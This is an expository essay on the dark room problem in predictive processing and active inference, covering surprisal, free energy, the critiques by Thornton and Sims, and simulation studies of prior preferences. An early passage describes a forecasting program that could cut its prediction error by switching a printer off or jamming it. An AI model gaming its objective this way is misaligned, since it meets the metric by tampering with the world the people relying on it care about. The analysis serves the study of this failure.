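# The dark room problem in predictive processing and its lesson for AI predictors that can influence their inputs

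## Surprise, free energy and prediction error

Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain works by predicting its own sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has defended a broader claim, the free-energy principle, on which one can describe anything that keeps itself in existence, from a bacterium to a person, as minimizing a quantity that stands in for how improbable its sensory input is. Most versions of both ideas cover action as well as perception. This raises the dark room problem, because an animal that acts only to make its input predictable should, it seems, find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. A similar worry applies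 to artificial systems. If engineers train a program to predict well, and the program can also influence what it predicts, it can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable.

### Surprisal

Take an office printer that jams on one working day in five, and a program that forecasts each morning whether it will jam. Suppose the program gives a jam probability 0.2 and the printer jams. The surprisal of the jam is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A day without a jam had probability 0.8, so its surprisal is only 0.22. In general, for an observation o and a model m:

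surprisal(o) = −ln p(o | m)

An event that the model treats as certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The m matters because an event has surprisal only relative to a model. A program whose model put the chance of a jam at 0.9 would have registered 0.11 for the same jam. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, explain the m as a reminder that any reasoner must start from some prior before it can learn anything, and then drop the symbol to save space. Many other writers drop it too, which makes the dependence easy to forget.

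Many of them also shorten "surprisal" to "surprise", which Buckley and colleagues observe has caused much confusion. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is under a model, and it can be low when a person feels surprised or high when they don't. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, repeats the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a magician who smuggles an elephant onto the stage. The audience expects something of the sort at a magic show, so the surprisal is low, but they still gasp. Television static has high surprisal but bores a viewer within seconds. If a screen has 10,000 pixels, each black or white at random, even a perfect model of static assigns every frame a surprisal of about 6,900. Itti and Baldi used this case, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses as the snow-screen paradox, to argue for a different measure,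 "Bayesian surprise". *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes it as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. Once the viewer has concluded that the set is showing static, further frames hardly change those beliefs.

### The two parts of average surprisal

The entropy of a source is its average surprisal under its own true probabilities:

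H(p) = −Σ p(o) ln p(o)

For the printer this comes to 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22, or 0.50. A program that knows the true odds and nothing more will average 0.50 a day. A program that announces fifty-fifty every morning will average ln 2, or 0.69. The excess of 0.19 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, a number that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The same split holds for any source and any model (as long as the model gives some probability to everything that can happen). Since −ln q(o) equals −ln p(o) plus ln[p(o)/q(o)], averaging over what really happens gives

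average surprisal = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where D is the divergence. Machine-learning researchers call the left-hand side log loss or cross-entropy.

*A Measure of Information Available for Inference* states that the environment determines the entropy, while a neural network reduces its surprise by optimizing its internal states. This is correct for a predictor that only observes its inputs. Such a predictor can reduce the divergence to zero, but it cannot reduce the entropy.

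If the program switches the printer off, the printer never jams again. The program then forecasts no jams, and its average surprisal falls to zero, which better forecasting alone could not have achieved. A predictor that affects its inputs can lower the entropy as well as the divergence. It can do this in ways nobody wants, because average surprisal does not measure whether the printer works. A program that could feed the printer crumpled paper could jam it every morning, forecast a jam every morning, and also reach zero.

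How much the program gains by influencing the printer also depends on whether it can change its forecast. If it must always forecast a 50% chance of a jam, its surprise is 0.69 nats a day whatever the printer does, so interfering gains it nothing. If it must always forecast a 90% chance, it can minimize its surprise, at 0.11 nats a day, by making sure the printer jams every day.

Surprisal is also used to grade forecasters. Under the log score, a forecaster announces probabilities and then receives a penalty equal to the surprisal of the actual outcome, so lower totals are better. The average penalty is the entropy plus the divergence, so as long as the true odds stay fixed, the forecaster does best by announcing them honestly. If the printer has a one in five chance of jamming each day, announcing 0.2 gives an average daily penalty of 0.50, compared with 0.54 for announcing 0.1 and 0.53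 for announcing 0.3. A forecaster who gives an outcome zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. But if the staff respond to the announcement, by servicing the printer or by loading it more heavily, the entropy and the divergence both depend on the number announced, and the argument for honesty no longer holds as it stands.

### Variational free energy

Buckley and colleagues use a fish to explain why a living thing should keep its surprisal low. Successful fish are typically surrounded by water. A fish out of water is in a very improbable state for a fish, and if it stays there its body breaks down. *Answering Schrödinger's question* makes the general point in terms of entropy: an organism can function in only a limited set of states, so one that survives keeps returning to a small number of them.

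An organism has no direct way to find the surprisal of what it senses, because its input has hidden causes and the probability of the input is a sum over all of them. Suppose the printer's paper is damp on one day in four, that damp paper jams half the time, and that dry paper jams one time in ten. These numbers make up a generative model, a joint probability P(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that produce them. The probability of a jam is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, which is 0.2, as before. This sum has only two terms, but thirty independent yes-or-no causes would have more than a billion combinations. For models as complex as organisms would need, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) call the calculation intractable in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*.

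Variational free energy gets around this. Let q(s) be the organism's current guess about the hidden states, and P(s | o) the correct conclusion that Bayes' rule would draw from the observation. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) takes the most direct route, which is to start with surprisal and add the divergence between the guess and the correct conclusion:

F = −ln P(o) + D[q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

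So far this looks like no progress, since the formula contains two things that the organism cannot compute. But the divergence is just the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln P(s | o). The term −ln P(o) does not depend on s, so one can move it inside that average, and P(s | o) times P(o) is the joint probability P(o, s). What remains is

F = average under q of [ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

This form of F contains neither intractable term, so the organism can compute it from its guess, its observation and its generative model. Because a divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal, and the two are equal exactly when the guess is the correct conclusion. The reason for thinking that a brain might minimize this bound is that it can evaluate F but not surprisal.

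When the printer jams, the program's estimate of the chance of damp paper is still 25%, and free energy is 1.90. Updating the estimate by Bayes' rule raises it to 62.5% and lowers free energy to 1.61, which is the surprisal of the jam. Revising the estimate further can't lower free energy, because the jam has happened and the model assigned it a probability of 0.2.

Adjusting the guess does not change the surprisal of an observation already made, although Da Costa and colleagues write that it keeps surprise low. Buckley and colleagues correctly state that revising beliefs gives the organism an approximation to its surprisal without reducing it, and that to reduce it the organism must act on the environment and change what it senses. Changing the model itself can also lower surprisal, by making the next jam less improbable. Friston, Thornton and Clark count this separately from perception,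 since it alters the form and architecture of the agent and can take as long as evolution does.

F also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the guess has moved from what the organism believed before the observation, and accuracy is how well the guess explains the observation (the average of ln P(o | s)). So an organism that minimizes F looks for an explanation that fits the observation without moving further than necessary from its prior beliefs.

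The name "free energy" comes from physics, where Helmholtz's free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. F is similarly an average "energy" (here −ln P(o, s)) minus the entropy of the guess. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the borrowing to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network from 1995. They stress that the two quantities are formally related but not the same, so a brain that minimizes variational free energy does not necessarily minimize its thermodynamic free energy.

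### Revising the prediction or changing the world

Prediction errors enter once one assumes that all the noise is Gaussian and that the guess is sharply peaked around a single best estimate. Under those assumptions, Buckley and colleagues show, free energy reduces to a sum of squared errors plus terms that depend only on the variances. In the simplest case, where the input is just a noisy reading of the hidden state, the part that matters is

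½ [ Πₒ (o − μ)² + Πₚ (μ − μ̄)² ]

Here o is the observation, μ the current estimate, and μ̄ the value the organism expected beforehand. Each Π is a precision, the inverse of a variance, and sets how much an error counts.

Suppose someone expects bathwater at 37 degrees, but the signal from their skin indicates 41. If the signal and the expectation are equally precise, an estimate of 39 minimizes the precision-weighted sum of squared errors. The best estimate is 40 if the signal is three times as precise, and 38 if the expectation is. Each of these estimates leaves some error; 39, for example, is two degrees from both the signal and the expectation. Running the cold tap until the signal indicates 37 removes both errors. Sims likens the choice between changing the estimate and changing the water to a scientist's choice between revising a theory and running an experiment, although a scientist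 would normally want an experiment that could contradict the theory.

In perception, the brain uses precision to separate signal from noise. Sims imagines someone measuring the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro during the Olympics. The reading is far above the forecast but is a poor guide to the trend, so it would be a mistake to revise the forecast much. A brain that gives such an error low precision will mostly ignore it, whereas an error with high precision forces a revision.

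On this account, precision weighting also lets the brain start a movement. A movement begins as a prediction of the bodily sensations it would produce. Before the arm moves, this prediction is false, and signals from the muscles and joints contradict it. If those signals had high precision, the brain would revise the prediction and the arm would stay still. So, as Sims explains, the brain has to temporarily give them very low precision. The prediction then persists until reflexes make it accurate by moving the arm.

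### Three theories of different scope

The three labels in this literature overlap, and authors use them differently. "Predictive processing" is a claim about brains, and its defenders disagree about how much of the brain it covers. Sims distinguishes three versions. The minimal version explains some perceptual processes, perhaps only vision. The mixed version adds some motor processes and allows for mechanisms that don't use a model of the causes of sensation. The maximal version holds that all the brain does is minimize prediction error.

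The free-energy principle applies more broadly, to all biological processes on every timescale, including those in organisms with no neurons. It is also a different kind of claim. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, say that it is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which gives a ball's path only once the details of the throw are specified. Similarly, they say, applying the free-energy principle with a specific generative model gives a theory that evidence could refute.

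Active inference is the account of action that goes with the free energy principle. It holds that agents act to make their observations match their predictions. Da Costa and colleagues use the term more widely, to include perception, planning and learning. In their version, an agent chooses among plans by a related score for the future, called expected free energy. They also distinguish active inference as a principle from a "process theory", a hypothesis about which computations in the brain carry it out. An experiment on neurons can count against the hypothesis without counting against the principle.

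Because of these differences, the dark room objection applies to every theory that explains action by the reduction of surprisal or prediction error. Sims exempts the narrower view that vision works by predicting retinal input, since it includes no claim about where animals choose to go.

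## Why minimizing prediction error seems to recommend a dark room

The dark room became a problem only when theories of perception grew to cover action as well. The mathematician David Mumford recalls in *Work on Biology and Psychophysics of Vision* that most neurophysiologists in the early 1990s thought the nerve fibers running back from higher to lower sensory areas of the cortex only directed attention to parts of the incoming signal. He thought these fibers carry predictions. In *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II* (1992), he proposed that the higher area sends down a reconstruction of what the lower area should be registering, and the lower area sends back only the features that the reconstruction failed to predict, so it would send back nothing if the reconstruction were perfect.

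Clark's *Whatever next?* (2013) describes brains that support both perception and action by matching sensory input to predictions. If a brain could only see, it could reduce its prediction error about a busy street only by predicting the street better. An animal that can also act can reduce the error more easily by leaving the street for somewhere with less to predict.

Thornton published a comment called "Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle" in 2010, and Friston replied in the same journal. Friston, Thornton and Clark continued the argument in their 2012 dialogue. As Sims sets out the objection, a creature that stayed in a place without stimuli would have no food or mates and would die without offspring. Since animals don't live like this, critics conclude that something other than minimizing surprise must drive animal behavior.

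### A room and a street

Suppose an agent can spend its time in a dark room or on a street. In the room it always sees darkness. On the street it sees one of eight equally likely sights at a time, and no sight helps it predict the next. The agent knows which place it is in and has learned an accurate model of both.

In the room, the agent gives darkness a probability of 1, so its average surprisal is −ln 1, or 0. In the street, each sight has a probability of 1/8, so the average is ln 8, or 2.08 nats (the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms). Further study of the street won't lower this average, because the agent's model already matches the true probabilities and 2.08 nats is the street's entropy. If the agent acts only to lower its average surprisal, it will go into the room and stay there.

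Any place the agent can predict perfectly would score 0, whether or not it is dark. A brightly lit room with one unchanging picture on the wall would, and so would the street if the eight sights always came in the same order and the agent had learned that order. Critics sometimes confuse minimizing surprise with minimizing stimulation. As Sims reconstructs their reasoning, any stimulus changes the agent's state, so any stimulus must be at least slightly surprising. That is a mistake if "surprising" means having high surprisal, because a fire alarm that goes off at exactly the expected moment has a surprisal of zero, however loud it is. The dark room objection survives this correction, but it applies to predictable places, whether or not they are quiet.

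### Three meanings of "minimize surprise"

The agent in the example had accurate models, but the instruction to minimize surprise doesn't specify whether an agent's model has to be accurate, or whether it matters at all. "Surprise" can therefore refer to at least three different quantities.

One of them is the raw entropy of the sensory input, which depends only on how often each input occurs, not on the agent's beliefs. Friston and colleagues write it as H(s), where s is the sensory input, to distinguish it from H(s | m), the average surprisal relative to a model m. The room has a raw entropy of 0 and the street has 2.08, whether the agent is a bat, a person, or a newborn that has never seen either place. An agent that minimized raw entropy would always choose the room, though it could get the same result by staying in the street and shutting its eyes.

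If an animal's model is fixed, whether staying in a dark room minimizes its surprisal depends on that model. Suppose an animal is born with a model that gives darkness a probability of 0.01, divides the rest equally among the eight street sights, and never changes with experience. Darkness then has a surprisal of 4.61 however long the animal sits in it, while the street averages 2.09, so the animal will leave the room. If the fixed model instead gives darkness a probability of 0.9, surprisal averages 0.11 in the room and 4.38 in the street, so the animal will stay. Friston's answer to Thornton, in brief, is that evolution gives each species a model under which its own habitat is unsurprising.

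An animal with a fixed model will prefer the dark room if the model gives darkness a higher probability than each single sight in the street, even if the street is more probable overall. If the eight sights share the remaining probability equally, this happens whenever darkness has a probability above one in nine. Suppose someone spends eight hours of every day in a dark bedroom and the other sixteen in the street, and their fixed model gives darkness a probability of 1/3 and each sight 1/12. Darkness then has a surprisal of 1.10, and every sight in the street has a surprisal of 2.48. Minimizing surprisal would keep this person in the bedroom all day, even though their model correctly describes how they live. To get them out, the model would need more detail, for example that darkness goes with night and the street with day.

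The remaining possibility is surprisal under a model that keeps learning. Suppose that an agent starts with no idea what to expect in either place, so it gives each of the nine possible observations a probability of 1/9. It then learns separately about each place by counting. After n looks at the room, all of them dark, it gives darkness a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 9)

The first look has a surprisal of 2.20 nats in either place, so the agent initially has no reason to prefer one to the other. In the room, surprisal falls to 1.61 on the second look, to 0.55 after ten looks and to 0.08 after a hundred. In the street, average surprisal falls from 2.20 to 2.08 and levels off. Over its first hundred looks, the agent accumulates about 27 nats in the room. Even an agent that knew the street perfectly from the start would average 208 nats there over the same number of looks.

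So a learner with no initial preference comes to prefer the room. Learning removes the divergence term from its average surprisal, leaving only the entropy. With enough experience, a learner that can revise all its expectations will therefore rank places by entropy alone. The animal that gave darkness a probability of 0.01 would do the same if its model could change. It would find the room extremely surprising at first, then get used to it.

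### Hunger

The agents discussed so far can only see. A real animal also senses the state of its own body (interoception), and in an empty room it will soon be hungry. Sims defends predictive processing by arguing that an animal predicts the bodily states that go with having enough to eat and drink, so hunger and thirst are surprising. Staying in the room is then a poor way to minimize surprise, which Sims says the critics overlooked because they considered only senses like vision and hearing.

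The problem with this reply is that hunger in an empty room is easy to predict. An animal that hasn't eaten for two days has good reason to expect that it will still be hungry in an hour. If it is, its prediction was correct, so eating wouldn't reduce any error. Clark describes such a creature in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (The Brains Blog, 2015). It sits in a quiet, dark corner, and its predictions "of darkness and silence and lack of food" all come true.

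Whether hunger drives the animal out therefore depends on whether its expectation of how often it will be hungry can change. Suppose that each hour the animal observes what it sees and whether it is hungry, and that the surprisals of the two observations add up. The street has plenty of food. The animal has already learned that the room is dark, and it is born expecting to be hungry in one hour out of twenty. If nothing can alter that inborn expectation, an hour in the room has a surprisal of 3.00, all of it from hunger. An hour in the street has a surprisal of only 2.13, so the animal goes out to eat.

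Now suppose the animal's expectation changes with experience, and starts as if it were based on 200 hours, ten of them hungry. After fourteen hungry hours in the room, the probability it assigns to hunger has risen from 5% to just over 11%, and the room has become the less surprising of the two places. Each further hour there makes hunger less surprising, so the animal's prediction error keeps falling while it starves.

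Sims reaches the same difficulty with a different argument. He points out that if an inborn expectation is just another belief in the brain's model, nothing explains why it doesn't update when the evidence goes against it. He considers whether the body itself might hold the expectation fixed, for example through its metabolism, but that would leave unexplained how the brain's computations take account of a fact about metabolism that the brain does not represent. Either way, for hunger to explain why the animal leaves the room, the animal must have an expectation that two days of contrary evidence cannot change.

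### Thornton's dilemma

How surprising an input is depends on the animal's model, so a theory that animals reduce surprise must specify which model they use. In the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, Thornton's main complaint is that the theory doesn't specify the model. He imagines going to watch a football match and finding all the players running around the edge of the pitch. He can get rid of the surprise by deciding that this must be an athletics meeting, but the sight was surprising only because he arrived with the idea of a football match. It would be circular to say that people acquire such ideas by reducing surprise, because without an idea of what should happen there is no surprise to reduce.

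The theory could do without such ideas if the probabilities were the frequencies with which the agent has received different kinds of raw data, with no interpretation of what the data mean. The agent that learned about the room and the street by counting was of this kind, and Thornton likewise concludes that such an agent should block out its senses altogether or go to the nearest dark room and never move again. The theory would then make a definite but absurd prediction about behavior.

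The alternative is to let agents have any model. This removes the dark room problem, because for any animal that avoids the room, some model makes the room surprising. But if the animal had stayed in the room, some model would have fit that too. We can suppose that an animal in the street assigns darkness a probability of 0.01 and that an animal in the room assigns it 0.9, and then both minimize surprise. No observation of where animals go could count against the theory, so it seems, in Thornton's words, to be "stating something that is true by definition".

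To show how much freedom the choice of model leaves, Thornton describes four robots, MIN1 to MIN4, whose job is to film football from good angles. All four minimize surprise and differ only in how they assign probabilities to what their cameras pick up. During a match, a blob of pink pixels appears in the top right corner of the image.

MIN1 works out its probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects. Pink is a possible but unlikely color for an object in a football stadium, so MIN1 registers moderate surprise. It moves to get a crisper view of the pink blob's edge and crashes into a barrier on the way. MIN2 uses the statistical properties of the image itself. An image full of blobs is the least surprising kind under its model, so it does nothing. MIN3 looks only at how each pixel relates to its neighbors, and a smooth patch of color is very improbable under its model. It wanders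 around the stadium at random until it finds a back room containing a tartan flag, which is close to the checkerboard pattern that is most likely under its model.

MIN4 has roughly the model a person would have, including the rules of football, social norms and how solid objects behave. It correctly concludes that the blob is a pink elephant in the middle of the pitch. This is extremely surprising, so MIN4 flees to look for a more predictable environment.

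None of these robots does its job. MIN3 finds its own equivalent of the dark room, although a person might think the flag was the most striking thing in view. MIN4 has by far the best model of the four, yet it avoids something that any camera operator would want to film. So even a robot that models a football stadium about as well as a person does can be useless if it uses that model only to avoid surprise.

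Clark replies in the dialogue that the choice of model is less free than Thornton makes it look. If the robots have to survive and reproduce, selection will eliminate the ones whose ways of assigning probabilities lead them to act badly. This constraint is real, but it comes from whoever wants the match filmed (or, for animals, from predators and the food supply), not from the instruction to minimize surprise, which all four robots already follow. Friston holds that selection would favor the robot with the lowest average free energy, but MIN2 registers very little surprise from the beginning, and it never moves. Clark then makes a similar point. To say which robot is best, one has to assume a job for the robots and a period of time to average over, and he can find nothing in the free-energy account that determines either.

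### Niche, exploration and empirical content

Sims argues that people who raise the dark room problem have several related concerns in mind, and that the usual answer to one leads to the next.

A defender of the theory has to explain where an animal's actions take it, if not to a dark room, and why. The defender could fall back on the mixed version of predictive processing, in which a separate system learns by trial and error which actions bring food. Sims thinks few defenders will want to do this, because much of the appeal of predictive processing is that it explains perception and action by a single mechanism. Most say instead that the animal's model makes its usual habitat unsurprising, but then they have to explain where the model came from. It can't all be learned, because the regularities in the environment are there for every species to learn, yet cave animals seek out the dark and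 their neighbors above ground don't. Sims infers that an expectation peculiar to one species must be innate.

Even if a defender can explain all this, and the animal goes where its species belongs, it still isn't clear why it would play or explore there, or take advantage of a lucky find. Sims borrows examples from Gershman and Daw, two critics of the theory. If a wolf eats deer only because eating deer is the normal state of its ancestors, it has no reason to eat more than usual when deer suddenly become plentiful. By the same reasoning, someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, because being rich would be an improbable state for her. In both cases, what the agent's history makes probable differs from what would be good for it. People also seek out the unexpected, and Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, treats this as a prima facie conflict with the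 picture of the brain as a device for minimizing prediction error.

A defender can answer the lottery example by adding a deeper expectation. Perhaps the woman expects, at some level that evolution has fixed, to have food and other resources. The money would help fulfill that expectation, so she takes the ticket. This may be right, but it raises Sims's remaining concern, about empirical content. The more freely a theorist can add expectations to fit what an animal has done, the less the theory rules out. Sims quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who objects that whatever tautologies do, "they don't explain why things happen". Sims is less troubled by this, since biologists have long faced a similar complaint about natural selection and almost nobody concludes that natural selection is an empty idea. Even so, a theorist who gives darkness a probability of 0.01 only after watching the animal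 walk out of the room has not explained why it left. The theorist would need independent evidence, obtained beforehand, of what the animal expected.

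## The reply from prior preferences

In the 2012 dialogue, Friston answers that the free-energy principle concerns H(s | m), which is relative to the animal's own model, rather than the raw entropy H(s) that the critics have in mind. He grants that a dark room minimizes H(s), but it keeps H(s | m) low only for an animal whose model predicts darkness. He compares any other animal to a fan who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty. There is little to look at, so the raw entropy is low, but the fan is surprised until they realize they have come on the wrong day.

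The earlier animal with a fixed distribution is in the same position as the fan. It assigns darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the eight street sights about 0.124. The room has lower raw entropy than the street, but the animal's surprisal is 4.61 nats per look in the room and 2.09 in the street, so it leaves the room.

Writers on active inference call such a distribution the agent's prior preferences. It is "prior" because the agent has it before observing anything, and a "preference" because the agent acts to bring about the observations that are probable under it. Whether this solves the dark room problem depends on where the distribution comes from and whether experience can change it.

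### Evolution as the source of the model

Friston counts the body as part of the model. An eye that responds only to certain wavelengths, for instance, embodies an assumption about the light that the animal will meet. An afternoon in the dark can't revise an assumption of that kind, which goes some way towards answering the worry that an animal would simply get used to the room. (It doesn't answer Sims, who wanted to know how the brain's computations take account of a fact that only the body holds.)

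The assumptions differ between species because evolution has fitted each species to a different place. For some animals, avoiding surprise means staying in the dark. Friston and colleagues mention troglophiles, cave-dwelling animals that have evolved to model and navigate caves. Friston concludes that dark-room agents can exist only if some creatures can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. He admits that this is a tautology and says that natural selection rests on the same one.

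Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, work back from survival to the distribution, as with the fish out of water. Human core temperature is close to 37 degrees nearly all the time, so a reading of 29 or 41 has high surprisal and signals danger. An animal whose distribution peaks where its kind does well keeps itself alive by keeping surprisal low. The distribution must also cover warning signs. Treating being eaten as improbable helps a mouse only if it acts beforehand, so it must also treat the sudden shadow of a bird of prey as improbable and avoid places where a bird could see it.

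Defenders of the principle often add that surprise should be averaged over a long period, and that the occupant of a dark room will eventually need food. But this helps only if hunger stays surprising, so the long-run reply also needs a distribution that is set by the conditions of survival and that a few days of experience can't change.

Friston also makes a stronger claim about evolution, that for any given environment a single model has the lowest free energy and the greatest chance of survival. Clark objects that many kinds of animal share a wood and all seem to get by. Friston replies that one could, in principle, rank these animals by the average surprisal of what they sense.

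Such a ranking seems to bring back the dark room problem. An animal that lives in the room and gives darkness a probability of 0.99 has an average surprisal of 0.01 nats. No animal in the street can get below 2.08 nats, however well it has evolved to live there. The animal in the room ranks higher unless the room kills it. Friston allows for this by saying that a creature which keeps its entropy low only briefly has a high average surprisal and low fitness. But then the animal in the room ranks lower because the room has no food, and one would have to know that already to predict which animal evolution will favor.

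### Writing a preference down

In a computer simulation, a programmer takes the place of evolution. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, describe how a program can hold the distribution. It keeps a list, called C, with one number for each possible observation, and the number is the natural logarithm of the observation's preferred probability. For the animal above, the list would contain −4.61 for darkness and −2.09 for each street sight. (Bruineberg and colleagues define C with the opposite sign, as a cost, so the same letter can mean opposite things in two papers.)

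Only the differences between these numbers matter. If the programmer adds 4.61 to every entry, the list becomes 0 for darkness and 2.52 for each sight. To recover the probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. Darkness gives 1 and each sight gives about 12.4, for a total of 100, so the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.124 as before. The same list could serve as a table of rewards, with 2.52 points for each sight and none for darkness. In this sense a preference distribution is the same thing as a reward function, up to an added constant. Multiplying the entries does change the probabilities. If the programmer doubles them, the probability of darkness falls to about 0.0008, and the agent becomes much more averse to it.

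Sajid and colleagues agree that one can read a reward function as a log preference, or the reverse, but they say that the two kinds of agent use it differently. An agent that maximizes reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state. An active inference agent tries to make its observations follow the preferred distribution, so it should spend some time on the less probable ones too. It compares plans by their expected free energy, which includes preferences through a term that many authors call risk, the divergence between the observations the agent expects under a plan and those it prefers. Risk equals the average surprisal of the expected observations under the preferred distribution, minus the entropy of the expected observations.

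The person who sleeps eight hours a day in a dark bedroom has a fixed model that gives darkness a probability of 1/3 and each street sight 1/12. The surprisal is 1.10 for the bedroom and 2.48 for the street, so if the person minimized surprisal alone, they would never get up. Subtracting the entropy gives the risk, which is still 1.10 for the bedroom but only 2.48 − 2.08, or 0.41, for the street. Sajid and colleagues also have their agents choose between plans with probabilities given by a softmax of the negative scores. If risk is the whole score, the person chooses the bedroom one time in three and the street two times in three, which matches their eight hours of sleep a day.

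Expected free energy includes both risk and ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Risk is the whole score only if each sight reveals exactly what is going on in the street. If the eight sights are pure noise, ambiguity adds the 2.08 nats back to the street's score, and the bedroom again has the better score.

### Agents with and without preferences

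Bruineberg and colleagues argue that giving an agent preferences changes when its free energy is at a minimum. Without preferences, an agent reaches the minimum by correctly inferring the hidden structure of its environment, and it chooses actions that make its observations less ambiguous. An agent with preferences must instead bring about the observations it prefers. For example, someone under a painfully hot shower can explain the sensation by the temperature of the water, but still reaches for the tap. Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent with preferences to a crooked scientist who changes the world to make their predictions come true. They conclude that this solves the dark room problem, because people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

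This argument rests on the equations. The simulations by Bruineberg and colleagues don't test it, because all their agents had preferences. Sajid and colleagues came closest to testing it. They put agents on a frozen lake of nine squares. One of two squares holds a Frisbee, which is the goal, and the other is a hole, but the agent doesn't know at first which is which. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of these squares or has made 15 moves, and reaching the Frisbee earns 100 points. The agent's preferences were 4 nats for the rewarding outcome and −4 nats for the unrewarding one, so it expected the first to be about 3,000 times as likely as the second.

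Over 200 runs of 500 episodes, with the Frisbee always in the same place, agents with these preferences averaged 99.88 points. Agents with no preferences averaged 50.03, because they fell into the hole as often as they reached the Frisbee. This behavior is sensible for an agent that only seeks information, since finding either square shows where the other one is, and after that the agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular.

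Preferences can also keep an agent from exploring. In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues gave agents a penalty for the hole and nothing for the Frisbee. The hole might be in either of two squares, so the agents avoided both, used up all 15 moves in every episode and averaged zero points. Two kinds of reinforcement learning agent, which learn from rewards instead of preferences, did the same under the equivalent reward function. An agent whose only preference is to avoid something can satisfy it by never going near anything new, so having preferences of some kind isn't enough to make an agent explore.

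Bruineberg and colleagues built agents that started in one corner of an 8 × 8 grid and preferred to reach another corner without stepping on "closed" squares. Each agent could see only the square it was on and plan only one move ahead. An agent that learned quickly found the shortest open route by its third 16-move trial and followed it from then on. An agent with more confidence in its initial beliefs needed more evidence about each square. Once it was convinced that the squares ahead were closed, it stayed on an open square short of the target. It still preferred the target but found no acceptable way to get there.

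Bruineberg and colleagues then let the ground change, so that each visit to a square made it more likely to be open, as walkers wear a path across a lawn. Agents that learned slowly kept taking the direct route over closed squares and eventually opened a shortcut, without representing that they had done so. Agents that learned quickly never went back to squares they had found closed, so they missed a path that their own visits had opened. Quick learners had the lowest free energy when the ground was fixed, but when it could change they remained mildly surprised, because they kept altering what they were trying to predict.

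### Strong preferences and intermediate goals

In most simulations, researchers take the preference distribution for granted. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, varied it and kept the task the same. Their agents had to get from the top left to the bottom right of a 3 × 3 grid in four moves, with no obstacles, while learning what each action did. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six reach the goal. Some agents had hard preferences, with nearly all the probability on a single square, and others had soft preferences, which spread it according to distance from the goal. Half the agents of each type also had intermediate goals, meaning a separate preference distribution for every step along a path. Each of the four kinds had ten agents, and each agent played 200 episodes.

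All the agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without intermediate goals, the success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. These agents spent 15% of their time at the goal with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. The maximum possible was 20%, since the goal was four moves away and each episode had five steps. With ten agents of each kind, a gap of 0.8 percentage points is very weak evidence that soft preferences are better.

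Agents without intermediate goals did worse because, when plans are scored by risk, one that an agent has hardly tried can look much better than one that it knows will work. Suppose an agent's preferences give the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. It knows that a familiar plan will reach the goal on the fourth move. The first three moves put it on squares that it doesn't prefer, at a risk of 4.61 each, and the last move has a risk of 0.08, so the total is 13.9. The agent also has a plan that it has hardly tried, and for all it knows, each move could leave it on any of the nine squares. The risk of that is 1.91 a move, or 7.6 in total.

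Torresan and colleagues found this happening in their simulations. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, largely because they were so uncertain where the failing plans led. They still succeeded because they chose each move by adding up the support for it across all the plans. Only the agents with both hard preferences and intermediate goals avoided the problem. At each step, their preferences put nearly all the probability on the next square of a single path, so a plan that followed this path matched them almost exactly. Agents with soft preferences and intermediate goals still didn't rate any successful plan clearly above the failing ones, so they also relied on adding up support across plans. The agents with intermediate goals learned less about the rest of the grid, while the others eventually discovered all six routes. Without intermediate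 goals, then, a strong preference can lead an agent to favor plans because it can't predict their results, which is nearly the opposite of the dark room problem.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Hard preferences correspond to rewards that come only at the goal, and soft preferences to rewards that increase along the way to it. They add that someone generally has to specify the distribution in advance, because active inference agents can't work out what they ought to do.

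### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can nevertheless learn some preference distribution. Sajid and colleagues started their agents on the frozen lake with no preferences and had them build preferences by counting the outcomes they observed. In one set of runs, the agents found the hole first. An agent that falls into the hole stays there, so these agents repeatedly observed themselves in it and came to prefer it. In other runs, the agents kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. Sajid and colleagues then had agents learn the layout of the lake as well, which at first made every square worth visiting. This curiosity delayed the preference for the hole, but after five trials the agents went straight to it.

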